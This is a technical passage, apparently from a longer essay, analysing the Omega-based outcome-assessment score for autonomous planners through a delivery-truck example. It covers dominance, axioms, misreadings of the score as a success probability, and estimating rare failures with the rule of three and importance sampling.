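The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the mean return exceeds the threshold. Keating and Shadwick had the equivalent result for Omega, which equals 1 when the threshold is at the mean and decreases as the threshold rises. This is a little awkward for outcome assessment, because the main objection to the value function was that an average hides the risk of losing the cargo, yet a supervisor who approves every delivery with a positive score is also comparing an average with a threshold. Changing k doesn't avoid this problem, because it never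 changes the sign.

A wider spread of returns increases the denominator and pulls the score towards 0 from either side. This lowers a risky plan's score when the mean return is above the threshold and raises it when the mean is below. This is why the safe road scores higher than the short cut at a threshold of -100 but lower at 100, although both have a mean return of 0.

If no available plan meets the standard on average, the default score tends to favour the gamble. That is reasonable if the doughnuts are worthless after nine steps, because the safe truck is then certain to fail. It is harder to defend if the bakery also loses a truck to capture and the -1000 penalty understates that loss.

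The identity also shows how far the score is congruent with the planner's average return. A plan whose mean return is above the threshold always scores higher than one whose mean is below it. When both means are on the same side of the threshold, the plan with the higher mean can score lower, so the congruence is not strict. For example, with a threshold of 0, a road that always takes nine steps returns 100 and scores 1. A short cut that succeeds 80% of the time, with the same returns of 600 and -1400 as before, has a higher mean of 200 but scores only 200 / 760 = 0.26.

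### When better returns guarantee a better score

Some improvements are uncontroversial, such as a new bypass that saves the truck a step in some runs and changes nothing in the others. First-order stochastic dominance makes this precise. Plan A dominates plan B if, for every level z, A is at least as likely as B to return more than z. Equivalently, their cumulative probabilities satisfy F_A(z) ≤ F_B(z) for every z.

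If plan A dominates plan B, A's outcome score is at least as high as B's. At order 1, this follows from the integrals in Omega. The average excess (UPM) is the integral of 1 - F above the threshold, and the average shortfall (LPM) is the integral of F below it. If F_A is nowhere above F_B, A's average excess is at least as large as B's and its average shortfall is no larger. The score rises with UPM and falls with LPM, so A's score is at least as high.

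The same argument works for any order above 0, because integration by parts then gives

UPM_α = α ∫ (z - z*)^(α-1) [1 - F(z)] dz, over z above z*

LPM_α = α ∫ (z* - z)^(α-1) F(z) dz, over z below z*

At order 0 the result is immediate, since dominance makes A at least as likely as B to succeed. The proof needs finite partial moments, which heavy-tailed returns may not have, but the returns of a truck with a step limit always have them. The result also allows ties, because a plan that already scores 1 can improve without any change in its score.

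First-order dominance settles only easy comparisons. The short cut is more likely to return over 500, but the safe road is more likely to return over -500, so neither dominates the other.

Second-order dominance covers more cases by assuming that people dislike risk. Under this rule, A dominates B if A has no larger an average shortfall at any threshold whatsoever. The safe road dominates the short cut in this sense, because it has the same mean and no spread. Rewriting the gain-loss ratio shows when it agrees:

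UPM_1 / LPM_1 = 1 + (E[Z] - z*) / LPM_1

If one plan second-order dominates another, its mean is at least as high and its LPM_1 is no larger. Its ratio is therefore at least as high whenever the dominated plan's mean meets the threshold. If that mean is below the threshold, the dominant plan's ratio can be lower, as it is for the two roads at a threshold of 100.

### Axioms for a measure of performance

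The same boundary at the mean appears in a more abstract treatment by Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*. They asked which properties any measure of financial performance should have, and called a measure that has them an index of acceptability. Such an index assigns a number to a position X, the uncertain profit or loss from an investment. For outcome assessment, X is the margin Z - z*. Biagini and Pınar list the axioms as follows:

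- Non-negativity: the index is never below 0.
- Monotonicity: if one position does at least as well as another in every possible situation, its index is at least as high.
- Quasi-concavity: a portfolio that mixes two positions has an index at least as high as the lower of theirs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every profit and loss by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged.
- Continuity from above: if a series of positions gets steadily worse and approaches a limit, the indices fall towards the index of the limit.

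The gain-loss ratio is non-negative and monotone. It is also scale-invariant, since doubling every margin doubles both the average excess and the average shortfall.

The ratio meets the quasi-concavity axiom only among positions with a non-negative mean. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One investment gains 1 in a wet year and loses 2 in a dry one, and another gains 1 in a dry year and loses 2 in a wet one. Each has a ratio of 0.5. Splitting the money equally between them removes the risk but also any chance of a gain. The investor loses 0.5 every year, so the ratio falls to 0.

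Assigning an index of 0 to every position with a negative mean could repair this, but the repair looks worse than the failure. It would turn every negative score on the outcome scale into -1, so a supervisor could no longer tell a difficult map from an impossible one. The axiom also has little to do with choosing a route, because one truck cannot take two roads at once. A planner could toss a coin between two policies, but then each partial moment is a weighted average of the two originals, so the score always lies between the scores of the two policies. The investor's problem returns if the bakery splits a load between two trucks on different roads.

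Later work relaxed the axioms. Rosazza Gianin and Sgarra dropped scale invariance in 2013, and Righi (2021), in *Star-shaped acceptability indexes*, generalized both their approach and the original. Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Metrics*, keep monotonicity but apply the mixing rule only when one of the two positions is certain. The gain-loss ratio satisfies this weaker rule even when the mean is negative. Mixing in a certain profit scales the risky margins down and then raises them all by the same amount, which cannot reduce the ratio. Mixing in a certain loss can reduce the ratio, but a certain loss has a ratio of 0, so the mixture cannot fall below the lower of the two.

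The continuity axiom causes a problem in the 0/0 case, where a plan always lands exactly on the threshold. A plan that always clears the threshold has an infinite ratio, however small the margin, so continuity from above would require an infinite ratio in the 0/0 case too. Biagini and Pınar call this awkward for any index and prefer continuity from below. That rule would make the plain gain-loss ratio 0, because the ratio is 0 for every plan that always misses the threshold, however narrowly. The two rules would give the safe road opposite scores at a threshold of 0, so the 0/0 convention has to be based on what the threshold means.

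### Stress and loss aversion

Cherny and Madan also connect acceptability to stress testing. In a stress test, one makes bad results more likely than the model predicts and checks whether the average result is still positive. The more stress a position can undergo with its average still positive, the higher its index.

A gain-loss ratio of λ ≥ 1 means that the mean still reaches the threshold if every result below the threshold becomes λ times as likely relative to the results above it. For equally likely returns of -5 and 25 and a threshold of 0, the ratio is 5. Multiplying the odds of the loss by 5 raises its probability from 1/2 to 5/6, and the new mean is 25/6 - 25/6 = 0. A supervisor can therefore read a score of 2/3, which corresponds to a ratio of 5, as meaning that the plan's mean would still reach the threshold if the odds of falling short were five times those predicted, as long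 as the sizes of the gains and losses are right.

The ratio can also be interpreted in terms of loss aversion. Biagini and Pınar analyse it with a utility function in which a unit of loss weighs λ times as much as a unit of gain. A person with this utility finds a plan acceptable when UPM_1 - λ LPM_1 is at least 0, which means the gain-loss ratio is at least λ. At k = 1, the minimum acceptable score is therefore (λ - 1) / (λ + 1). A supervisor who counts losses double should approve only plans that score 1/3 or more.

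This partly answers the complaint that the default score ignores loss aversion. The supervisor can add loss aversion afterwards by asking for a higher score, without recomputing anything. But λ applies equally to a slight delay and a lost cargo, so it can't represent extra aversion to large losses. The supervisor would still need a higher-order partial moment below the threshold for that. In finance, Cherny and Madan developed four measures that, they argue, improve on the economic properties of both the Sharpe ratio and the gain-loss ratio.

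### Grading a plan and searching for one

Biagini and Pınar accept that the gain-loss ratio has good properties for judging a given position, but they object to the best ratio available in a whole market. Some portfolio achieves this best ratio if there are finitely many possible situations, but if there are infinitely many, the best ratio may be infinite, or portfolios may approach it without any reaching it.

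In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option pricing, the highest achievable ratio of expected gain to expected loss is typically infinite. Trades can exploit extreme events whose market price is far out of line with their probability, and more extreme events give higher ratios without limit. For example, if a claim costs 0.0001 and pays 1 with a probability of 1%, the buyer gains 0.9999 in 1% of cases and loses 0.0001 in the other 99%, for a ratio of about 101. Selling overpriced claims also works. A seller who receives 0.02 for a claim that pays 1 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a ratio of about 204, but occasionally loses almost fifty times the usual profit.

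Scale invariance causes a different problem for an investor who already owns a risky asset and wants to offset its risk. By placing a large enough bet elsewhere in the market, the investor can make the asset negligible and bring the ratio of the combined position arbitrarily close to that of the bet alone. The ratio is then almost useless for judging whether the asset's risk is covered.

In *Weakening the Gain–Loss-Ratio measure to make it stronger*, Voelzke (2015) proposed a more general ratio that remains usable with continuous probabilities and includes the original as a limiting case. In *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, Caporin, Costola and colleagues note that researchers use Omega both to rate funds and to optimize portfolios, then question its use more broadly.

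These objections barely weaken outcome assessment as Israelsen and colleagues define it, because the method uses the score only to grade a finished policy, not to search for the one with the highest ratio. The truck's simulation also has finitely many states and a step limit, so an infinite market is a poor model of it.

However, a score meant for grading policies can easily be used to search for them. Israelsen and colleagues mention early work in which an analysis based on outcome assessment helped to adapt and focus the training of simulated lunar rovers. If engineers went further and trained a truck to maximize the score itself, a best policy would exist because the simulation is finite, but it might be a poor one. With a threshold of 0, a truck that always arrived in nine steps would already score 1, so finding a safe six-step road would not raise its score. On a map where no policy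 could reach the threshold on average, training would often favour a risky short cut over a safe road with the same mean return.

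## What a score does and does not say about success

Suppose the planner's score for tomorrow's delivery is 0.82. A supervisor might take this high score to mean that an acceptable result is likely, and conclude that the truck will probably succeed.

The score is high on a scale that ends at 1, assuming the planner ran enough rollouts and used the standard steepness of k = 1. (At k = 2, the same returns would score 0.98.) The conclusion about the real truck also depends on an accurate model, which only real runs can test. But the middle step of the argument fails even with a perfect model and unlimited rollouts, because a high score at order 1 does not mean that an acceptable result is likely.

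Published descriptions of the score make this mistake easy. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to give users reasons to trust a machine, describes a scale from complete lack of confidence in achieving the mission's objectives to complete confidence. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues wrote that the score measures how much probability lies on each side of the threshold, which is true only at order 0. Israelsen and colleagues say in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that mid-range positive values make net gains "more likely" in an average run, but at order 1 a positive score guarantees only that the mean return is above the threshold.

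### Two plans with the same score

Take a threshold of 0 and two plans:

- The steady plan returns +10 in 99% of runs and -100 in the other 1%.
- The long shot returns +980.1 in 1% of runs and -1 in the other 99%.

The steady plan has an average excess of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and an average shortfall of 0.01 × 100 = 1. The long shot has an average excess of 0.01 × 980.1 = 9.801 and an average shortfall of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The ratio of excess to shortfall is 9.9 for both plans, so both score 8.9 / 10.9, or about 0.82, even though the steady plan succeeds 99% of the time and the long shot only 1%.

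Caporin and colleagues write Omega, the gain-loss ratio, as a product that explains how this happens. With p for the probability of success:

UPM_1 / LPM_1 = [p / (1 - p)] × [average excess in successful runs / average shortfall in failed runs]

The first factor is the odds of success. The second is the size of a typical success divided by the size of a typical failure. The product is 99 × 0.1 for the steady plan and 1/99 × 980.1 for the long shot, both equal to 9.9. Larger successes can always offset low odds, so any score strictly between -1 and 1 can occur with any success probability strictly between 0 and 1. A plan that succeeds once in a million runs would score 0.82 if its successes were about 9.9 million times as large as its failures.

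Many tasks don't allow such extreme returns, so a high score gives some information about success. With a threshold of 0, the doughnut truck can exceed it by at most 900. Its returns come in steps of 100, so a failed run falls short by at least 100. A typical success is then at most 9 times as far from the threshold as a typical failure, so a ratio of 9.9 requires odds of success of at least 1.1, or a probability of at least 52%. If every failure is a capture, the smallest shortfall is 1100, for a capture after one step, and the same ratio requires a success probability of at least 92%. A supervisor would need to know the rewards to make this calculation.

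If the returns follow a bell curve, each score corresponds to exactly one success probability. A score of 0.82 corresponds to about 82%, and a score of 0.5 to about 67%. The truck's returns had two peaks, so this conversion would not apply to them.

A more accurate reading of the order-1 score comes from rearranging it:

(1 + I_O) / 2 = UPM_1 / (UPM_1 + LPM_1)

A score of 0.82 means that returns above the threshold account for about 91% of the total distance between the planner's simulated returns and the threshold. *Comparative risk aversion vs. threshold choice in the Omega ratio* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2024) describes the same relationship in terms of odds. Omega equals the odds of success under a transformed return distribution. At any one threshold, the transformation amounts to weighting each return by its distance from that threshold.

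Scores at the ends of the scale are more informative about success, except that a score of -1 may include runs that landed exactly on the threshold. For example, if the truck arrives after exactly ten steps in half its runs and the gang catches it in the rest, its score at a threshold of 0 is -1, although half the runs are acceptable.

In Israelsen and colleagues' artificial examples, a plan scores 1 whenever all its returns are above the threshold, whatever the margin, so a guaranteed return of 0.01 would be enough. This contradicts their description of a score of 1 as certainty that the agent will "vastly overperform".

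### Do the proposed remedies work?

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can have the same score. They computed the score for twelve artificial distributions, each with only one or two possible returns, and found two kinds of ambiguity.

Two plans can get the same score when their probabilities match but the returns of one are all larger by the same factor. For example, an even chance of +25 or -5 scores 2/3, and so does an even chance of +250 or -50. Plans can also get the same score when a gain or loss is larger in one but proportionally less likely. Israelsen and colleagues say that a moderately positive score could come from likely small gains with very unlikely large losses, or from an unlikely large gain with likely small losses. The steady plan and the long shot are an extreme case of this.

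They suggest three ways to resolve such ambiguities: using an order of 2 or higher, setting separate thresholds for gains and losses, and plotting the score against the threshold, which gives a confidence profile. They also recommend order 0 for tasks where the margin matters less than the probability of success. The table applies these to the two plans.

| Method | Steady plan | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
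| Order 1, threshold 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Order 0, threshold 0 | 0.98 | -0.98 |
| Order 2, threshold 0 | -0.005 | 0.9998 |
| Order 1, returns from -10 to 0 neutral | 0.83 | 1 |
| Order 1, threshold -0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Order 1, threshold 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Order 1, threshold 20 | -1 | -0.37 |

With order 2, the plans get different scores, but the one that fails 99% of the time scores close to the maximum. Squaring turns its rare gain of 980.1 into about 960,000, while its common loss of 1 stays at 1. The steady plan's rare loss of 100 becomes 10,000, which slightly outweighs its frequent gains of 10, each of which becomes 100.

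Using order 2 only for losses, as Farinelli and Tibiletti's ratio allows, does not change the ranking. With order 1 above the threshold and order 2 below it, the steady plan has a ratio of 0.99 and the long shot 9.85. That ranking makes sense for someone who must avoid losing 100, because the long shot never loses more than 1, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the next run will succeed. An order between 0 and 1 reverses the ranking. At order ½, the steady plan scores 0.94 and the long shot -0.52.

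Higher orders don't resolve the other ambiguity. If two plans each have one possible gain and one possible loss, with the same probabilities and the same order-1 score, the gain is the same multiple of the loss in both plans, so their scores also match at higher orders. For example, at even odds, returns of +25 and -5 give a ratio of 25 at order 2, and so do returns of +250 and -50.

A neutral band also favours the long shot. Lowering the bound for losses to -1 removes all of the long shot's losses but reduces the steady plan's loss only from 100 to 99. Raising the bound for gains by 5 halves the steady plan's margin of 10 but barely affects the long shot's margin of 980.1. If the band covers losses of up to 100, the plans tie again, both with a score of 1.

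The confidence profile is more useful because it contains more information. Klar and Müller (2018), in *On Consistency of the Omega Ratio with Stochastic Dominance Rules*, show that the full curve of Omega against the threshold determines the whole distribution of returns. The average shortfall at a threshold t is

LPM_1(t) = (E[Z] - t) / (Ω(t) - 1)

at every threshold except the mean itself, where the formula gives 0/0. The slope of this shortfall is the probability of falling short. When the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the steady plan's average shortfall rises from 1 to 1.01 and the long shot's from 0.99 to 1.98. The increases, 0.01 and 0.99, are the two failure probabilities.

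Few supervisors would work out a failure probability from a graph this way. A quick look at the profile probably wouldn't help them either, because the curves cross at 0 and again at about 8.9. The steady plan scores higher between those points, and the long shot scores higher just outside them. Balter and colleagues suggest using Omega curves to pick out promising options for the decision-maker to examine with other tools.

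The planner can also report a much simpler measure, the share of rollouts that met the threshold. Reporting "99% of simulated runs succeeded" next to the score of 0.82 distinguishes the two plans and needs no extra simulation. The two figures also give the typical size of a failure relative to a success. Dividing the ratio of 9.9 by the odds of 99 gives 0.1, so the steady plan's failures are typically ten times as large as its successes.

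Balter and colleagues also discuss using a quantile, where the user chooses a probability and the planner reports a return. The steady plan returns at least 10 in 95% of runs, while the long shot returns at least -1. At 99.5%, the steady plan's figure drops to -100 and the long shot's stays at -1, so the choice of probability matters as much for the quantile as the choice of threshold does for the score.

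### Should a better policy get a better score?

The congruence requirement, that the score should rank policies in the same order as the value function, also fails in simple cases. Israelsen and colleagues derive from it the condition that one policy can count as more competent than another only if its summary is at least as high. They intend this condition as a test for candidate summaries, in which a designer takes a task with a known optimal policy, compares that policy with worse ones, and checks that the summary falls when the value does.

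The policy a solver prefers can have a lower score than one it rejects. For example, with a threshold of 0, one policy might return +30 or -10 at even odds, while another always returns +6. Without discounting, their values are their mean returns, 10 and 6, so a solver picks the first policy. Its average excess over the threshold is 15 and its average shortfall is 5, so its score is (15 - 5) / (15 + 5) = 0.5. The second policy never falls below the threshold, so its score is 1.

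The certain policy would score higher however favourable the gamble was. Balter and colleagues point out that any certain return above the threshold has an infinite Omega, which is higher than every finite ratio, and that all such certain returns tie. A certain +1 therefore scores above a plan that returns +1000 in 99.9% of runs and -1 in the rest, but only by about 0.000002. No supervisor would notice that difference, though a gap between 0.5 and 1 is much harder to ignore.

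Discounting can break congruence even without randomness. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 immediately and another earns 12 after three steps. At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 8.7, so the solver selects the first policy. In the truck example, outcome assessment adds up undiscounted rewards. If it did the same here with a threshold of 11, the selected policy would score -1 and the other would score 1.

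These failures suggest a problem with the requirement more than with the score. If the user's standard is a return of at least 0, a certain +6 always meets it, while a gamble with an even chance of -10 fails it half the time. The solver prefers the gamble, which is sensible over many repetitions, when the average matters most. A designer who applied the congruence test strictly would reject the score because it reflects a risk that the value function does not show.

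The odds version would fail the same test, with a score of 0 for the gamble and 1 for the certain +6. First-order dominance is a fairer test. It requires that the score never rise when a designer makes a policy worse at every level of return, and the score meets this requirement at order 1.

### When the mean is below the threshold

When a plan's average return is below the threshold, more risk raises the score toward 0 instead of lowering it. With a threshold of 0, a certain return of -1 scores -1. An even chance of +9 or -11 has the same mean, but its average excess is 4.5 and its average shortfall is 5.5, so it scores -0.1. An even chance of +99 or -101 scores -0.01. The score stays negative as long as the mean is -1, however wide the spread.

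The higher score is reasonable for someone who only wants to meet the threshold, because a guaranteed return of -1 never meets it and the gambles meet it half the time. But the order-1 score can also be higher for a gamble that makes success less likely. Suppose one plan has an even chance of returning +1 or -3, and another returns +89 in 10% of runs and -11 in the other 90%. Both have a mean return of -1. The second plan succeeds less often (10% of runs instead of 50%) and loses more when it fails (11 instead of 3), yet its score is about -0.05, compared with -0.5 for the first.

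Researchers in finance have argued about this effect in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, the ranking that all risk-averse people accept. Fong (2016), in *Stochastic dominance and the omega ratio*, argued that Omega, unlike the Sharpe ratio, is consistent with this ranking. Caporin and colleagues found similar claims in earlier work, including that of Biagini and Pınar, and showed that they do not hold in general. They compared two funds with bell-curve returns, one matched to the daily returns of the Dow Jones index since 1900 and the other with the same mean but twice the volatility. Any risk-averse investor would choose the less volatile fund, but both have an Omega of 1 when the threshold is at the mean, and the more volatile fund has the higher Omega when the threshold is above it.

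Klar and Müller show that if one plan second-order dominates another, the dominant plan's Omega is at least as high at every threshold up to that plan's mean. If the two plans have the same mean, the order reverses at thresholds above it.

With unequal means, the reversal can come at a slightly higher threshold. Klar and Müller compare a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 to one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The second describes a plan that is better on average and less risky, and its Omega is higher up to a threshold of 5/3. Above 5/3, the worse plan has the higher Omega. At a threshold of 2, for example, the worse plan scores -0.86 and the better plan scores -0.99.

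The worse plan also has the higher chance of success at that threshold, about 16% against 2%. For two bell curves, the rankings by Omega and by success probability always switch at the same threshold. So violating second-order dominance is not always a fault in a measure meant to predict whether a plan will meet a standard.

The strength of the effect depends on the threshold. In simulations by Caporin and colleagues, one extra percentage point of return offset about one extra point of volatility when the threshold was 0, and about four when it was 10%. They associate the higher-threshold trade-off with a greedy investor. A bakery that tightens its deadline without changing anything else could similarly make riskier routes look better.

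Balder and Schweizer (2017), in *Risk aversion vs. the Omega ratio*, recommend setting the threshold at the expected return of some benchmark and discarding any Omega below 1, as analysts do with a negative Sharpe ratio. For the truck, the benchmark could be the average return of a human driver on the same road network. A positive score would then mean that the truck does better than the driver on average. That meaning is clear, but it may not answer the supervisor's question, because a truck can do better than a poor driver and still lose too many doughnuts.

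Discarding an Omega below 1 means ignoring the size of every negative score. This would stop a supervisor from reading -0.05 as almost good enough when the plan fails nine times in ten, but it would also hide the difference between an impossible task and a difficult one. Reporting the success probability next to a negative score would prevent the same misreading and preserve that distinction.

### Why not report only the probability of success?

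A success probability alone does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster. Suppose that two trucks each arrive after four steps in 90% of runs, for a return of 600. In the remaining 10%, the first truck arrives after 11 steps, one step late, for a return of -100, while the gang captures the second after four steps, for a return of -1400. With a threshold of 0, both trucks have a 90% chance of success and an order-0 score of 0.8, but their order-1 scores are 0.96 and 0.59, respectively.

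When the mean is comfortably above the threshold, a riskier plan with the same mean can also get a higher order-0 score, but not a higher order-1 score. Suppose one plan has an even chance of returning +30 or -10, and another returns +30 in 90% of runs and -170 in the rest. Their means are equal, but the second plan is riskier in the sense of second-order dominance. Its order-0 score is higher (0.8 compared with 0), while its order-1 score is lower (0.23 compared with 0.5). The default order-1 score is the better guide here for a user who worries about rare large losses.

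Even the equal scores of the steady plan and the long shot make some sense if the user repeats the task many times and cares only about the total. Their mean returns are nearly the same, 8.9 and about 8.8. After 69 independent runs, the long shot is more likely than not to have won at least once, and one win of 980.1 more than offsets 68 losses. The operator of a large fleet could reasonably regard the two plans as similar if it can absorb the losses in the meantime, but a supervisor approving one delivery could not.

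The case for measuring size therefore depends on whether the rewards reflect how bad failures are for the user, and on how often the user will run the task. It supports reporting the order-1 score together with the probability of success, since neither can be calculated from the other. The table gives both for the main examples, with a threshold of 0.

| Possible returns | Success probability | Mean | Order-0 score | Order-1 score |
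|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (99%) or -100 (1%) | 99% | 8.9 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| +980.1 (1%) or -1 (99%) | 1% | 8.81 | -0.98 | 0.82 |
| +30 or -10 (even odds) | 50% | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +30 (90%) or -170 (10%) | 90% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| +6 (certain) | 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| -1 (certain) | 0% | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| +9 or -11 (even odds) | 50% | -1 | 0 | -0.1 |
| +1 or -3 (even odds) | 50% | -1 | 0 | -0.5 |
| +89 (10%) or -11 (90%) | 10% | -1 | -0.8 | -0.05 |
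| +600 (90%) or -100 (10%) | 90% | 530 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| +600 (90%) or -1400 (10%) | 90% | 400 | 0.8 | 0.59 |

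## Rare failures that the simulations may miss

The steady plan scores 0.82 instead of 1 only because 1% of its runs lose 100. The planner can count those runs only if some of them appear in its rollouts. Israelsen and colleagues assume that simulation can estimate the return distribution to any desired accuracy. Their 1,000 or 10,000 rollouts are plenty for a truck that is often captured, but may be far too few for a plan with rare, severe failures.

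The true score is the score the planner would get from unlimited rollouts in its own model. The estimated score comes from the batch of rollouts it ran. If a plan returns +10 with probability 0.999 and -10,000 with probability 0.001, and the threshold is 0, then the average excess is 9.99 and the average shortfall is 10. The true score is therefore -0.01 / 19.99, or about 0.

If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of failure, a batch of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing no failures. The estimated shortfall is then 0 and the reported score is 1. With 1,000 rollouts, this still happens in about 37% of assessments.

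| Failures in the batch | Chance, 100 rollouts | Score reported | Chance, 1,000 rollouts | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 1 | 9% | -0.82 | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | -0.91 | 18% | -0.33 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | -0.94 or lower | 8% | -0.50 or lower |

With 100 rollouts, the planner can't report a score close to the true one. Averaged over many batches, the reported score is about 0.83 for 100 rollouts and 0.26 for 1,000, so the estimate is biased upwards. With 10,000 rollouts, a batch with no failures is very unlikely, but the score still varies from 0.33 with 5 failures to -0.23 with 16, and about 94% of batches fall within that range.

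The usual error bars do not reveal this problem. If a batch misses the rare failure, its returns are identical and their standard deviation is 0. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed returns, has the same weakness. Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that resampling a batch without the rare value can only produce more batches without it. In the example, a bootstrap interval from 1,000 rollouts would miss the true score at least 37% of the time, even if its nominal error rate was 5%.

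### The rule of three

A clean batch does limit how common failures can be. If each rollout fails with probability p, then n independent rollouts are all clean with probability (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3

For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. A plan with a higher failure probability would produce a clean batch less than 5% of the time. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the present plan is below the bound, which would require some prior view of how often such plans fail.)

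After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.003. If the user knows that a failure means a shortfall of 10,000, the average excess is at least 9.97 and the average shortfall is at most 30. The score could then be as low as -20.03 / 39.97, or about -0.5, while the planner would have reported 1.

The same calculation gives the number of clean rollouts needed to guarantee a given score. That number is about 3RL/G, where L is the loss from a failure, G is the gain from a success, and R is the gain-loss ratio corresponding to the target score. Here L/G is 1,000, so the planner would need about 3,000 clean rollouts to guarantee a score of 0, 9,000 for 0.5 and 57,000 for 0.9.

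Real tasks can have much larger ratios. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car maker that judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car with one accident per 100 million miles would roughly break even, like the example plan. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car does better than break even.

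The doughnut truck is an easier case. If rollouts stop after 50 steps, the worst possible return is -6000, for a capture at the last step. Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in all 1,000 rollouts, for a return of 600 each time. Even if 0.3% of runs returned -6000 instead, the score would be (598.2 - 18) / (598.2 + 18), or 0.94.

### When nobody knows the largest loss

The truck's bound depends on knowing the worst possible return. Without such a limit, the rule of three can't bound the average shortfall (order 1). For example, if a failure had a probability of 0.001 and a shortfall of a billion, 37% of 1,000-rollout batches would contain no failures, even though the average shortfall would be a million.

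Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no analysis of the sample, however clever, can solve this problem. Romano and Wolf state the result for methods that produce confidence intervals for a mean and are meant to work for every distribution with finite moments of all orders. If such a method is certain to produce a bounded interval for even one of these distributions, its guaranteed coverage over the whole class is zero, which means that for some distributions the interval will almost never contain the true mean.

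For the average shortfall, the argument takes three steps:

1. Choose any method that turns n rollouts into a finite upper bound on the average shortfall. For some plan A, find a number B that the method's bound almost never exceeds.
2. Build plan B′, which behaves like plan A except that, with a tiny probability ε, it has a shortfall of (B + 1)/ε. Its average shortfall is at least B + 1.
3. Simulate plan B′. With probability (1 - ε)^n the extra loss never appears, so the rollouts look exactly like plan A's and the method almost always gives a bound of B or less, which is wrong.

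As ε shrinks, the chance of a wrong bound approaches 1. If ε is one in a million, 1,000 rollouts will miss the extra loss 99.9% of the time.

The theorem doesn't depend on power-law losses, which separately cause slow convergence. It covers procedures that decide as they go whether to collect more data. As Chen (2023) points out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, it also implies that even someone who knows the mean is one of two given values can't effectively tell from the sample which one it is.

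The theorem doesn't apply to the odds version of the score, because a probability, unlike an average loss, has a known range. After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, the score's lower bound is 1 - 2 × 0.003 = 0.994. That is a strong guarantee about how often the plan succeeds, but it doesn't account for how large the loss from a failure would be.

In a simulation, the designer can usually calculate a maximum loss from the reward function and the step limit. This maximum may be far larger than any loss the plan would cause, which would make the score's lower bound very loose.

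### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Plain sampling is slow for rare events. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, a 2026 paper on engineering reliability, gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability of about 10^-r with a 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) samples. The example plan would need about 100,000 rollouts.

Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating failures more often than the model predicts and then giving each one less weight. Let x stand for all the random draws in a rollout, p(x) for their probability under the planner's model and q(x) for their probability under the tester's altered version. Each rollout gets the weight

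w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated average shortfall is

LPM_1 ≈ (1/N) Σ w(x_i)(z* - z_i), over rollouts with returns z_i below z*

The weights cancel the alteration on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every failure that is possible under p.

If the tester in the example makes failures happen half the time, each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 100 rollouts fail, the estimated shortfall is 50 × 0.002 × 10,000 / 100 = 10, which equals the true value. The standard error is 1.0, compared with 31.6 for 100 plain rollouts. Plain sampling would need nearly 100,000 rollouts to match that.

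The average excess is easy to estimate from unaltered rollouts, since almost all of them contribute to it. A planner could use 100 unaltered rollouts to estimate the excess and 100 altered ones to estimate the shortfall, which would give the score a standard error of about 0.05.

This version is unrealistically easy because the tester already knows what causes the failure. A poor choice of q can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the loss has two equally likely causes, and the tester simulates one in half of the rollouts but the other in only 1 in 100,000. Nearly every batch of 100 will then give an estimated average shortfall of around 5 and a score of about 0.33. When the neglected cause does turn up, it has a weight of 50 and adds 5,000 to the estimate.

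Long tasks are also a problem because a rollout's weight is the product of the weights of all its random steps. Suppose the gang turns towards the truck at 30% of junctions in the model and the tester raises this to 60%. Each turn towards the truck then has a weight of 0.5, and each turn away 1.75. After ten junctions, the weights range from about 0.001 to 269, so a few rollouts can dominate the average.

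Changing the probabilities only in situations where they matter can limit this spread. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) presents a method that learns a different q for each state. For the truck, q could make the gang more aggressive only when it is close to the truck. On four test systems, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than plain sampling and the other importance-sampling methods tested.

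Another way to choose q is to train a surrogate, an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run, and use it to guess where failures lie. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) takes this approach for simulators that need a lot of compute. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds bounds on the failure probability that hold for a finite number of samples. DNV's article on that work, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, describes how to find the likely failure region, test there efficiently and then certify the resulting probability.

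Most of this research estimates how often a system fails, which is enough for order 0. At order 1, the tester should also favour larger losses. The ideal q is proportional to p(x) times the shortfall, because every weighted loss then equals LPM_1 and a single rollout would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing LPM_1, but it suggests that a tester who searches only for the most common failures can miss rarer ones whose larger losses contribute more to an order-1 score.

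### Splitting and stress testing

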